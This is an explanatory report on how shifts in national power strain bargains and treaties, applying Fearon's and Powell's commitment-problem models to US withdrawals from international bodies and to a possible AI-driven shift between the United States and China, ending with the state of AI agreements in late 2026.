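The most important recent withdrawals are those of the United States, which did more than any other country to found the post-war institutions. In January 2025 President Trump gave notice that the country would leave the World Health Organization, and it left a year later. In February 2025 he ordered a review of American membership in every intergovernmental organisation (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). On 7 January 2026 he announced withdrawal from 66 international bodies. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, for the third time on 31 December 2026.

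The list of 66 is less sweeping than it looks. In their 2026 brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the country belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, only a handful of which are on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization. Many of the other entries are forums, funds or UN offices. Some, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the country has no membership to give up. However, the list does include the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty that underlies later climate agreements.

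The United States keeps its veto in the Security Council and the largest share of votes in the World Bank. In the WHO and UNESCO it had one vote, like every other member. Before leaving UNESCO in the 1980s, it had demanded more say for the largest contributors, but according to Lipscy serious reform began only in 1999. Formal privileges seem to have given the United States a reason to stay in the institutions that grant them, but rising states want to change those privileges most.

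This pattern fits poorly with theories in which a rising state attacks an order and the order's founder defends it. Gilpin did allow for a declining power to reduce its commitments, and the United States has lost ground to China. But the US share of world output at market exchange rates is about the same as in the early 1990s, and the US economy has grown relative to those of Europe and Japan.

Changes in American policy explain more about US withdrawals from international institutions than shifts in the balance of power do. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe the United States moving away from other countries on human rights, arms control and climate. The first Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO in 2020, President Biden cancelled it in January 2021, and Trump gave notice again four years later, although the balance of power did not change direction twice in that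 time.

Power shifts may still have contributed indirectly. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild et al., 2024) describes how the United States turned from broad organisations it had helped to found towards smaller clubs, especially in trade. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped functioning in December 2019. Giving rising states more influence can keep them in an institution but make it less valuable to the founder, which may then leave.

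The statistics are of little use for predicting what happens next, because the United States is both a founding member and an economically powerful one, and the results for those two kinds of member suggest opposite outcomes. The early evidence from the WHO is mixed. In May 2025, after the United States had given notice of its withdrawal, the WHO's members adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think might have been impossible with the United States taking part. They also approved a budget for 2026–27 about a fifth smaller than planned, and agreed to raise their regular contributions.

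## When bargaining fails because power moves too fast

Britain lost its industrial lead to Germany over about thirty years of peace, yet in 1914 German leaders believed Russia would be too strong to fight within about three years. A theory of power shifts therefore has to explain why a shift's speed can matter as much as its size. Older theories trace major war to a gap between a state's strength and its share of the benefits. Since the 1990s, political scientists have used bargaining models to ask why states do not close that gap by agreement.

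### Power transition theory

A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, summarises the theory as arguing that industrialisation changes the distribution of power faster than the international order can adjust, which causes tension. Organski thought the danger was greatest when a dissatisfied challenger was drawing level with the dominant state. Gilpin similarly describes an order that no longer matches its members' strength.

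Critics object that these theories give states a reason to fight but do not explain why states act on it when war is so destructive. If a challenger could win a better position by force, the dominant state could offer it that position and spare both the war. The theories also leave the timing of war unclear. A challenger that is still growing has reason to wait, and a dominant state that expects a long and ruinous war should make concessions well before it starts.

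### Fearon's puzzle

Fearon turned this objection into a general puzzle. Both sides would normally prefer some peaceful division to a destructive war, so a rational explanation of war has to show what keeps them from agreeing to a division. An expected shift in power does not prevent agreement by itself. A rising state does not want to fight while it is weak, so it has good reason to offer its declining rival a deal that is generous both now and in later years.

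In Fearon's model, one state makes a demand in every round, and its rival accepts or goes to war. Suppose the first state will be stronger from the second round onwards. It will then demand as much as the rival would accept given its new odds of winning a war, and it cannot bind itself beforehand to demand less. Even if the first state gives up everything in the first round, the rival may still do better by fighting in that round, at the old odds.

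On this account, a declining state may start a preventive war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a hard bargain. Such a war can happen even when each side knows the odds exactly and knows that the other would rather avoid war.

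The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to fight now. But everyone expects it to accept those terms when they are offered.

### Powell's condition

Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition for this kind of failure. Two states divide a benefit of size 1 in every round, and state 1 is rising. The condition uses three quantities:

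- δ, the discount factor, is what a unit of benefit in the next round is worth today. It lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for patient states.
- B is the present value of all the benefits, now and in the future. It equals 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ).
- M1(t) and M2(t) are the present values that state 1 and state 2 could each lock in by using force in round t.

Fighting destroys some of the benefits, so M1(t) and M2(t) add up to less than B. The difference, B − [M1(t) + M2(t)], is the surplus the two states save by agreeing.

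State 2 will keep the peace only if an agreement gives it at least M2(t). In the current round, state 1 can offer it the whole benefit, which is worth 1. State 1's promises about the future have a limit, however, because it will be able to lock in M1(t+1) by force in the next round, and nobody would believe a promise to settle for less. At most B − M1(t+1) is then left for state 2, and today that is worth δ[B − M1(t+1)]. Bargaining fails if state 2 can get more by fighting:

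M2(t) > 1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)]

Because 1 + δB equals B, the right-hand side is the same as B − δM1(t+1). Swapping M2(t) and δM1(t+1) between the two sides, and then subtracting M1(t) from both, gives Powell's condition:

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

The left side measures how much state 1's power grows in one round, and the right side is the surplus from agreement. When the shift is larger than the surplus, state 1 cannot concede enough to prevent war, even though both states would gain from peace.

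To apply this to war, let p be state 1's chance of winning now, Δ the increase in that chance by the next round, and d the share of the benefits that fighting destroys. The winner takes whatever is left. So M1(t) is p(1 − d)/(1 − δ), M2(t) is (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ), and the surplus is d/(1 − δ). In the next round, state 1 can lock in (p + Δ)(1 − d)/(1 − δ). Putting these into the condition and multiplying by 1 − δ gives:

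δ(p + Δ)(1 − d) − p(1 − d) > d

For very patient states, δ is almost 1. The terms in p then cancel, leaving a simple rule:

Δ(1 − d) > d

### A worked example

Suppose fighting destroys a tenth of the benefits, so d = 0.1. The threshold for Δ is then 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If state 1's chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.6 in one round, Δ is 0.3, well above the threshold, and the bargain fails. If the same increase is spread evenly over ten rounds, Δ is only 0.03 in each, and no round reaches the threshold.

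Comparing the possible offers shows why. Suppose the states are somewhat less patient, with δ = 0.9, so that all the benefits together are worth 10. State 2 can expect 0.7 × 0.9 × 10, or 6.3, from fighting now. If state 1's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.3 to 0.6, state 1 will soon be able to lock in 5.4. The most it can credibly offer now is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 5.4), or about 5.1, which is less than 6.3, so state 2 fights. If state 1's chance will rise only to 0.33 by the next round, it can offer up to 7.3. State 2 accepts, and the two can revise the terms in the next round, after only a small change in the odds.

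Power shifts by the same total amount in both cases, but in one it moves further before the parties can compensate the loser and agree on new terms. The speed of a shift therefore matters relative to how often the parties can renegotiate. A five-year shift is gradual for states that revise their bargain every year, but sudden for states that cannot reopen it for ten.

### Slow shifts that still cause war

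Powell's condition is sufficient but not necessary for bargaining to fail. Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. This brings the bargaining models closer to Organski, who was concerned with changes over decades.

In an extended version of the example, state 2 can look beyond the next round and knows that its rival will have a 0.6 chance of winning after ten rounds. Whether the benefits it receives in the meantime make up for that depends on δ. If δ is 0.9, the first ten rounds contain about 65 per cent of the present value of all the benefits, so state 1 can offer a great deal while it is still weak. If δ is 0.99, they contain less than 10 per cent. The table shows the most that state 2 could get from any credible agreement, as a percentage of the total. Fighting at once would give it 63 per cent.

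| State 1's chance rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| In one round | 51 | 47 |
| Over ten rounds | 73 | 51 |

Only the gradual shift with δ = 0.9 allows peace. Very patient states would also fight over the gradual shift, even though no single round meets Powell's condition.

Frequent meetings are not enough to keep bargaining from failing. If two states meet every month instead of every year, power shifts less between meetings, but fewer benefits can change hands at each one. Renegotiation helps if the rising state hands over something valuable while it is still weak.

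### First strikes and strategic territory

Powell shows that the same mechanism explains two other dangers. One is an advantage to striking first. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack, which shifts power towards the rival during the crisis. For patient states, the threshold is the same as before, so with d = 0.1, talks break down if attacking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than about 0.11.

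The other danger arises when the disputed object is itself a source of power, as the Sudetenland was in 1938. Fearon found that such disputes need not cause war if small concessions shift power only slightly. But a mountain pass or river line can abruptly change the odds of winning a war. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Fearon suggests that the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and both countries then fought a war they would rather have avoided. In Powell's version, where fighting destroys a fixed share d of the benefits, war is certain only if the jump in the odds exceeds d/(1 − d), so a minor landmark would not be enough.

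### From fighting a war to quitting a treaty

The power in these models need not be military. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) finds the same mechanism in studies of coups, civil wars and party politics. In one study, a party that expects to be out of office for a long time ties its policy to rigid administrative rules. The policy then works less well, but the party's opponents cannot undo it. The condition requires only an action that secures a share of the benefits at some loss.

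Quitting a treaty can be such an action, though Powell does not extend the model to treaties himself. In that case, M1 and M2 stand for the parties' outside options, and the surplus is what they gain together by keeping the treaty.

Suppose a compute limit is worth 10 to two states together and δ is again 0.9. If the limit collapsed today, the rising state could secure 3 and the declining state 4, so keeping the limit produces a surplus of 3. But a technical breakthrough is about to raise the rising state's outside option to 8. The most the rising state can then credibly offer the declining state is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 8), or 2.8. The declining state does better by leaving at once with 4. If the breakthrough would raise the outside option only to 6, the offer could reach 4.6 and the treaty could survive, probably on different terms.

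In this example, the declining state quits first because its position outside the treaty is about to get worse. This may partly explain why von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that declining states were more likely to leave international organisations.

The analogy between war and leaving an organisation is loose in some respects. In the simplest models, war eliminates the loser and settles the division for good, while states that quit an organisation often come back. If a declining state's outside option is already poor, it gains nothing by leaving early and will probably accept worse terms instead. The calculation also assumes that the parties can transfer benefits to each other. They have little to transfer under a treaty that only forbids things, so the treaty may fail even when the surplus appears large enough.

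### Bargaining over the shift itself

Chadefaux asks why a rising state does not give up some of the strength it is about to gain. In his basic model, two states bargain over weapons and other sources of power as well as over benefits. They never fight, however large or fast the shift would have been. The rising state does not have to promise future restraint, because it has already given up the means to exploit its position.

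States have made bargains like this. When Russia won a series of victories over the Ottomans after 1769, Austria feared for the balance of power. Russia compensated Austria with a share of Polish territory in the first partition of Poland in 1772, which kept the peace between them. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 placed French and West German coal and steel under a common authority that could monitor production and impose fines. It let the German economy grow while making it harder for Germany to rearm unnoticed. Chadefaux also uses the Washington naval treaty as an example, and suspects that formal agreements are only a small share of such bargains, since governments often give up plans for conquest or rearmament that they expect others to resist. This is plausible but difficult to test, because such decisions are rarely recorded.

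Chadefaux argues that bargaining over power is sometimes impossible or would require too great a sacrifice. A state cannot hand over its morale or experience. Other capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, come in large steps, so a state may be able to concede only too much or too little. Often the same assets produce both prosperity and military strength. Chadefaux doubts, for example, that China would slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours. When he changes the model so that benefits and power cannot be separated, war becomes possible again, especially if the rising state cares less about the future than its rival does. Domestic politics and third countries can also make agreement harder.

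Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid power shifts result from decisions to arm, rather than simply happening. If a rival could see a weapons programme and would have good reason to attack because of it, the threat of preventive war should deter a state from starting one. But if the programme can be hidden, the state may arm in secret and hope to finish before it is discovered, and its rival may attack on mere suspicion. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

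This argument works well for weapons programmes but less well for economic growth, which no government starts or stops with a single decision. A technology with both civilian and military uses falls in between. A rival may see the investment clearly and still not know how much military power it will bring.

### What fighting would settle

The model also explains little about how wars end. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006) points out that unless a war eliminates one side, whichever side gains from the next power shift still cannot make believable promises. By the paper's count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory. If those states could make peace while the commitment problem remained, it is hard to see how the problem could have caused the wars.

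They therefore model war as a series of battles with negotiations in between. In their model, a surprise attack can shift power quickly and substantially, but such a shift is necessary for war, not sufficient. Peace fails when the states cannot credibly threaten to fight long enough to deter a surprise attack, because each would want to settle quickly once fighting began. As the war destroys resources, there is less to gain from continuing it, which can eventually make a settlement possible. The answer is simpler for some wars, because a limited attack can destroy the weapons programme or take the strategic ground that would have shifted the balance.

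Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, is more sceptical. He argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular crisis led to war with explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. At most, then, researchers can use the models to identify situations in which war is more likely.

Studies of past power shifts support this caution. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller (1992) notes that only some shifts led to war. He argues that leaders of declining authoritarian states preferred preventive war, while declining democracies accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces. His claim that no democracy has started a preventive war depends on how the term is defined. In *Putin's Preventive War*, Posen (2025) counts Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt as a preventive war. He applies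 the same logic to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, examined twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. He argues that war was likely when the declining state planned a war of manoeuvre, which promises a quick decision, and unlikely when it planned to wear the enemy down. This fits Powell's model quite well, because a government that expects a quick victory expects a smaller d, so a smaller shift in power is enough to make fighting worthwhile. For a patient state, the shift needed is about 0.43 if d is 0.3, but just over 0.05 if d is 0.05.

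### The historical cases

Nobody can measure p, Δ or d for past wars, or say exactly how long a round lasted, so the models can only be roughly compared with history.

Japan in 1941 is probably the closest match. Its planners expected their fleet to fall far behind the American one within three years, and the United States could not credibly promise not to use that advantage. An American oil embargo gave Japan another reason not to wait. In 1914, fear of Russia's growth gave Germany a similar motive. Fearon thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war but was not the only cause, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

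German rearmament after 1933 fits the theory less well. It was large and rapid, so Britain and France had good reason to fight early, yet they made concessions until 1939. Powell explains this by uncertainty about Hitler's aims. The concessions were partly a way to find out whether anything would satisfy him, and Britain went to war as it became more confident that nothing acceptable would. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he did not "see any way of accommodating him". Here better information made war more likely, the opposite of what most models of uncertainty predict. The slower rise of German industry and the American economy before 1914 is easier to reconcile with the theory, since Britain had decades to adjust.

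The theory does not apply to the Crimean War, because no large shift in power was under way in 1853. In 1870 the balance changed suddenly when Prussia defeated France, but Britain gave up the Black Sea clauses without fighting. The models can account for this because in them the decision to fight depends on how the harm from war compares with the value of what is in dispute, and few people in Britain thought the clauses were worth a war.

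Nuclear weapons make war much more destructive still. If fighting destroys half of everything at stake, the threshold for patient states is 0.5/0.5, or 1, and no change in the chance of winning can exceed that. This may help explain why the Soviet Union did not go to war to stop the rapid loss of its position in Europe between 1989 and 1991. But nuclear deterrence is expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that paying indefinitely to stay far enough ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war". Powell treats this as a separate mechanism, in which a state fights to escape the permanent expense of deterring its rival.

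Quitting a treaty usually does a state far less harm than fighting a war. A large and sudden shift in power might therefore end an agreement between nuclear-armed states without leading them to war.

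## How far and how fast AI could change the distribution of power

An agreement to govern AI could fail if AI suddenly and greatly changed the relative strength of the countries that signed it. The evidence on whether this will happen is uneven. Researchers can measure how well AI models perform and estimate who owns the chips. Claims about economic growth depend on economic models with untested assumptions, and most claims about military dominance are conjecture. In late 2026, the United States' AI models are several months ahead of China's, and it has about seven times as much computing power.

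### The American lead in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, American developers have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

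In July the Beijing company Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged it at least four months behind and probably six. British and American government testers found it well below the newest leading models at hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as almost closed. However, tests show little difference between good models when all of them score near the maximum, and the report also warns of growing doubts about the tests' reliability.

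How much a lag in months matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, seven months of progress is about eight points. In 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, yet Epoch AI puts that gap at eight points too. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A follower can therefore reduce its lag in months without getting any closer in ability. Mowshowitz says much the same of Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models at a time when each month brought more progress.

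METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. That November, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At that pace, a model seven months behind the leader has a time horizon about a quarter as long. But the tasks are mostly software tasks, and they do not measure economic or military strength.

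The gap in computing power is much wider. *Geopolitics of AI* collects Epoch AI's estimates. The four below each give a Chinese figure relative to an American one.

| Comparison | China as a percentage of the US |
|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 14 |
| Computing power of the AI chips made in 2026 by Huawei and by Nvidia | under 4 |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger and SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest | 7 |
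| AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms, and of OpenAI and Anthropic together | 10 |

The first row is based on an estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Such counts are incomplete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that its ownership figures for China leave out smuggled chips and the foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. Epoch doubts, however, that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap. Huawei's own chip production is limited mainly by a shortage of advanced memory. According to Epoch, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic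 supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

China has a seventh of the United States' computing power but is only months behind, partly because computing power and algorithmic efficiency are both growing so fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is equivalent to a further 2.8-fold growth a year. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about seven each year. If both countries grew at this rate and spent the same share of their computing power on training, the one with a seventh as much would be about a year behind. China does somewhat better than this rough model predicts, probably because its developers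 learn from American models and because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers.

Computing power also limits how many copies of a model a country can run. If AI systems take over a growing share of research and office work, a sevenfold advantage in chips could matter more than a lead of a few months in model quality.

### How a lead could compound

Suppose two economies start at the same size. One automates much of its research and production with AI and grows by 25 per cent a year, while the other continues at 5 per cent. After five years, the first has grown by a factor of 1.25⁵, or 3.05, and the second by 1.05⁵, or 1.28, so the first is about 2.4 times as large. Germany's manufacturing grew by a somewhat larger factor relative to Britain's before 1914, but this took 33 years.

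No large economy has grown by 25 per cent a year for five years. China averaged about 10 per cent over its three fastest decades. AI might make faster growth possible. Research depends on skilled people, whose number grows slowly, but if AI systems could do the research, a country could add researchers by building chips and power stations. These AI researchers would improve the chips, models and factories, and the extra output would pay for more AI researchers.

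In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a leading country might come to dominate world output without conquering anyone, because AI could make economic growth accelerate.

When growth accelerates, a rival that stays a fixed time behind the leader falls further behind in size. For example, a leader might grow by 5 per cent in the first year and then double its growth rate annually, to 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 per cent. A rival that starts at the same size might grow by 5 per cent in each of the first two years and then follow the same path, one year behind. The leader would be only 5 per cent larger after two years, but about two and a half times as large after six. With steady growth, a year's delay would always leave the rival the same percentage behind. In *Demonstrating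 Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) mention this kind of compounding as one reason the United States might develop AI that outperforms people at most mental work well before other countries do.

The conclusion depends on how long growth could keep accelerating. It might stop early because of shortages of electricity or metals, or because some experiments can't be sped up, such as growing crops or testing drugs on patients. A rival could also keep up by buying the leader's products or copying its methods, unless the leader withheld them. The evidence is better for the first step in the argument. METR found in November 2026 that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so machines can already do part of AI research. But this finding provides little evidence about how fast anyone could build factories.

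### Invention and adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power only as firms across the whole economy adopt them, which takes decades. Many other accounts attribute the rise of great powers to their dominance of a new industry. Before 1914 Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States gained more because it spread machine-based manufacturing through many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to run it. Japan led in several branches of electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers came into much wider use.

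If AI follows this pattern, a seven-month lead in models will not matter much. The country that gains most will be the one whose hospitals, factories and ministries learn to use them, and the shift will be slow enough for other governments to anticipate it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) why AI adoption may be slow. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, which can happen at different speeds. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

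AI may spread faster than electricity did, because an AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, whereas an electric motor could not help its buyer rebuild the factory. An improved model can also reach every customer on the day of its release. More importantly, Davidson's argument does not depend on the whole economy adopting AI at the start, since the first large gains could come from automated research inside a few companies. His disagreement with Ding is therefore mostly about whether those companies could raise national output before everyone else had adapted.

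Epoch's revenue figures, a rough measure of adoption so far, suggest that the American lead is larger in paid use than in quality, although Chinese developers earn little from the many models they give away. The historical pattern is probably the safer guide to national output, and it suggests a shift over a decade or more. It is less reliable for activities that need only computers and a few specialists, such as hacking and codebreaking.

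### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is enough power to impose one's will on all rivals and stay in that position. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state might gain one if it alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They expect rivals to threaten sabotage before any state gets that far. Mutual sabotage is one of four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Barnett and Scher doubt that it would be stable, because each side would have to see the other's projects and be able to disrupt them. In another scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They list turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a separate problem in that scenario.

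*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* names three possible routes to a decisive advantage: outgrowing the rest of the world, inventing weapons that nobody can counter, and destroying rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It estimates that a country with sole control of superintelligence would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining one. A reader who had spent some time on the question put the chance below 10 per cent, though neither figure comes from data.

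Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why a rising state's promises are hard to believe, doubts that AI could undo nuclear deterrence. He makes the case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, even for the United States. By the same reasoning, enormous growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

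An attacker could escape retaliation only with a first strike that destroyed nearly all the other side's nuclear weapons, or with an almost perfect defence. The first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time, and nobody could test it beforehand. Even an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 separately hidden launchers would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. A missile shield would face decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, and an enemy could smuggle warheads in by land or sea.

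That calculation assumes each launcher survives or fails independently. A flaw in a shared communications system could disable many at once, which makes a cyber attack the more plausible danger. Fearon expects states to respond by isolating their communications systems more thoroughly from outside networks and using codes printed on paper. He also thinks the damage from an attack on communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

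Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani raised similar doubts in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). Patell and Guest cite them to support the view that a decisive advantage would require several demanding technical conditions to be met at once, because the attacker must reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it can accept.

Fearon's argument is convincing for the conquest of a nuclear power, but that is a limited case. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of the countries that might sign an AI agreement would have to rely on an ally's. Nuclear threats are also less believable over minor interests. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory its nuclear-armed rival does not consider vital, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If only one side could shut down its enemy's military networks,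 its conventional attacks could be much stronger, at least for a while. So AI could change the distribution of power a great deal without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

### A discovery that one government hears of first

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, they had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to those standards. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's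 cyber agency had confirmed the discovery after a US briefing.

The first government to learn of such a weakness can repair its own systems before others know that theirs are exposed. Depending on the weakness, it might also be able to read foreign messages, including encrypted ones it recorded years ago, which no later repair can protect. There is no public evidence that the United States has used the discovery in this way, but foreign governments cannot check.

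This kind of advantage does not require factories or wide adoption, so Ding's argument hardly applies to it. But the advantage may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a developer some months behind could find them too. Other governments can also move to the newer standards now that they know of the danger, although replacing old software often takes years.

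### What could narrow the gaps

Open weights spread AI abilities most directly. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with enough chips can run the model and nobody can recall it. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match the level of one closed American model. It still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index. Developers that are behind can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot did this to some extent for Kimi K3.

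A rival could close the gap in a single step by stealing a model's weights, which are files, and copying them would avoid the whole cost of training. Stolen designs are useful too. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with two Chinese companies.

More efficient training helps followers reach any given level of capability. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that matching a model trained today would take only an eighth as much computing power in two years. But the leader gets the same savings and can use them to train a better model, so the gap at the top does not necessarily shrink. Open weights, theft and more efficient training also do not give a follower the chips to run a model on the leader's scale.

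### From states to companies

AI may also move power from governments to companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies also discovered the cryptographic weaknesses and decided whom to tell first. Fearon worries more that AI might help individuals and small groups make biological weapons.

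It is less clear that the companies' growth weakens the US government, which can regulate them and buy what they make. Patell and Guest note that the government has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts for military AI worth up to $200 million. They also cite research finding that after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program surpassed the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Foreign governments may therefore count the strength of American companies as American strength, even where Washington does not control it. An AI agreement signed only by states would limit chips and models that mostly belong to companies.

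### When governments only believe that power is shifting

News reports about the gap between the United States and China varied widely in the second half of 2026. In July, *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) suggested that the American lead, assumed to be six to 12 months, might have collapsed. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that the gap could shrink to weeks. The Associated Press published *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) in September. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was reporting that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Estimates based on closer study of the models changed much less, from about eight months in April to perhaps six in July.

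Even a mistaken expectation of a power shift can lead to war if governments act on it, as German fears of Russia may have done in 1914. Karl Mueller similarly argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that even if AI could never make a disarming first strike possible, fear that a rival was close to achieving one might lead to a preventive attack.

Kreps believes the most dangerous period is before very advanced AI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race might shorten this period. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors neglect safety and security to keep up. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which a close race discourages.

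Doubt can also make an attack less likely. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If a government thought each of these had an even chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, it would put the chance of all three at one in eight. That may be too low to justify a war that could turn nuclear, but it could be enough to make the government leave an agreement that limited its own AI programme.

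Governments can also miss a real shift. Another reader who commented on *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* expects even superintelligence to look mostly like an ordinary commercial product while its military uses develop out of sight. Public comparisons between countries cover released models, but the cryptographic weaknesses were found with unreleased ones. Foreign governments have to guess what those models can do, and a government that guesses too low could stay in an agreement that no longer protects its country.

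## What an AI agreement could say about changing power

No international agreement yet limits how powerful an AI system a state or company may build. Governments have signed declarations and arranged talks, and researchers have drafted treaties. Anyone who drafts such a treaty has to decide who will control it, how its terms can change and how a party can leave. Each decision involves guessing which states will be strong years later.

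### Agreements in December 2026

The most recent multilateral text is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The declaration was still open for signature. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine countries, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added. Neither list included Google, Meta, or the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power.

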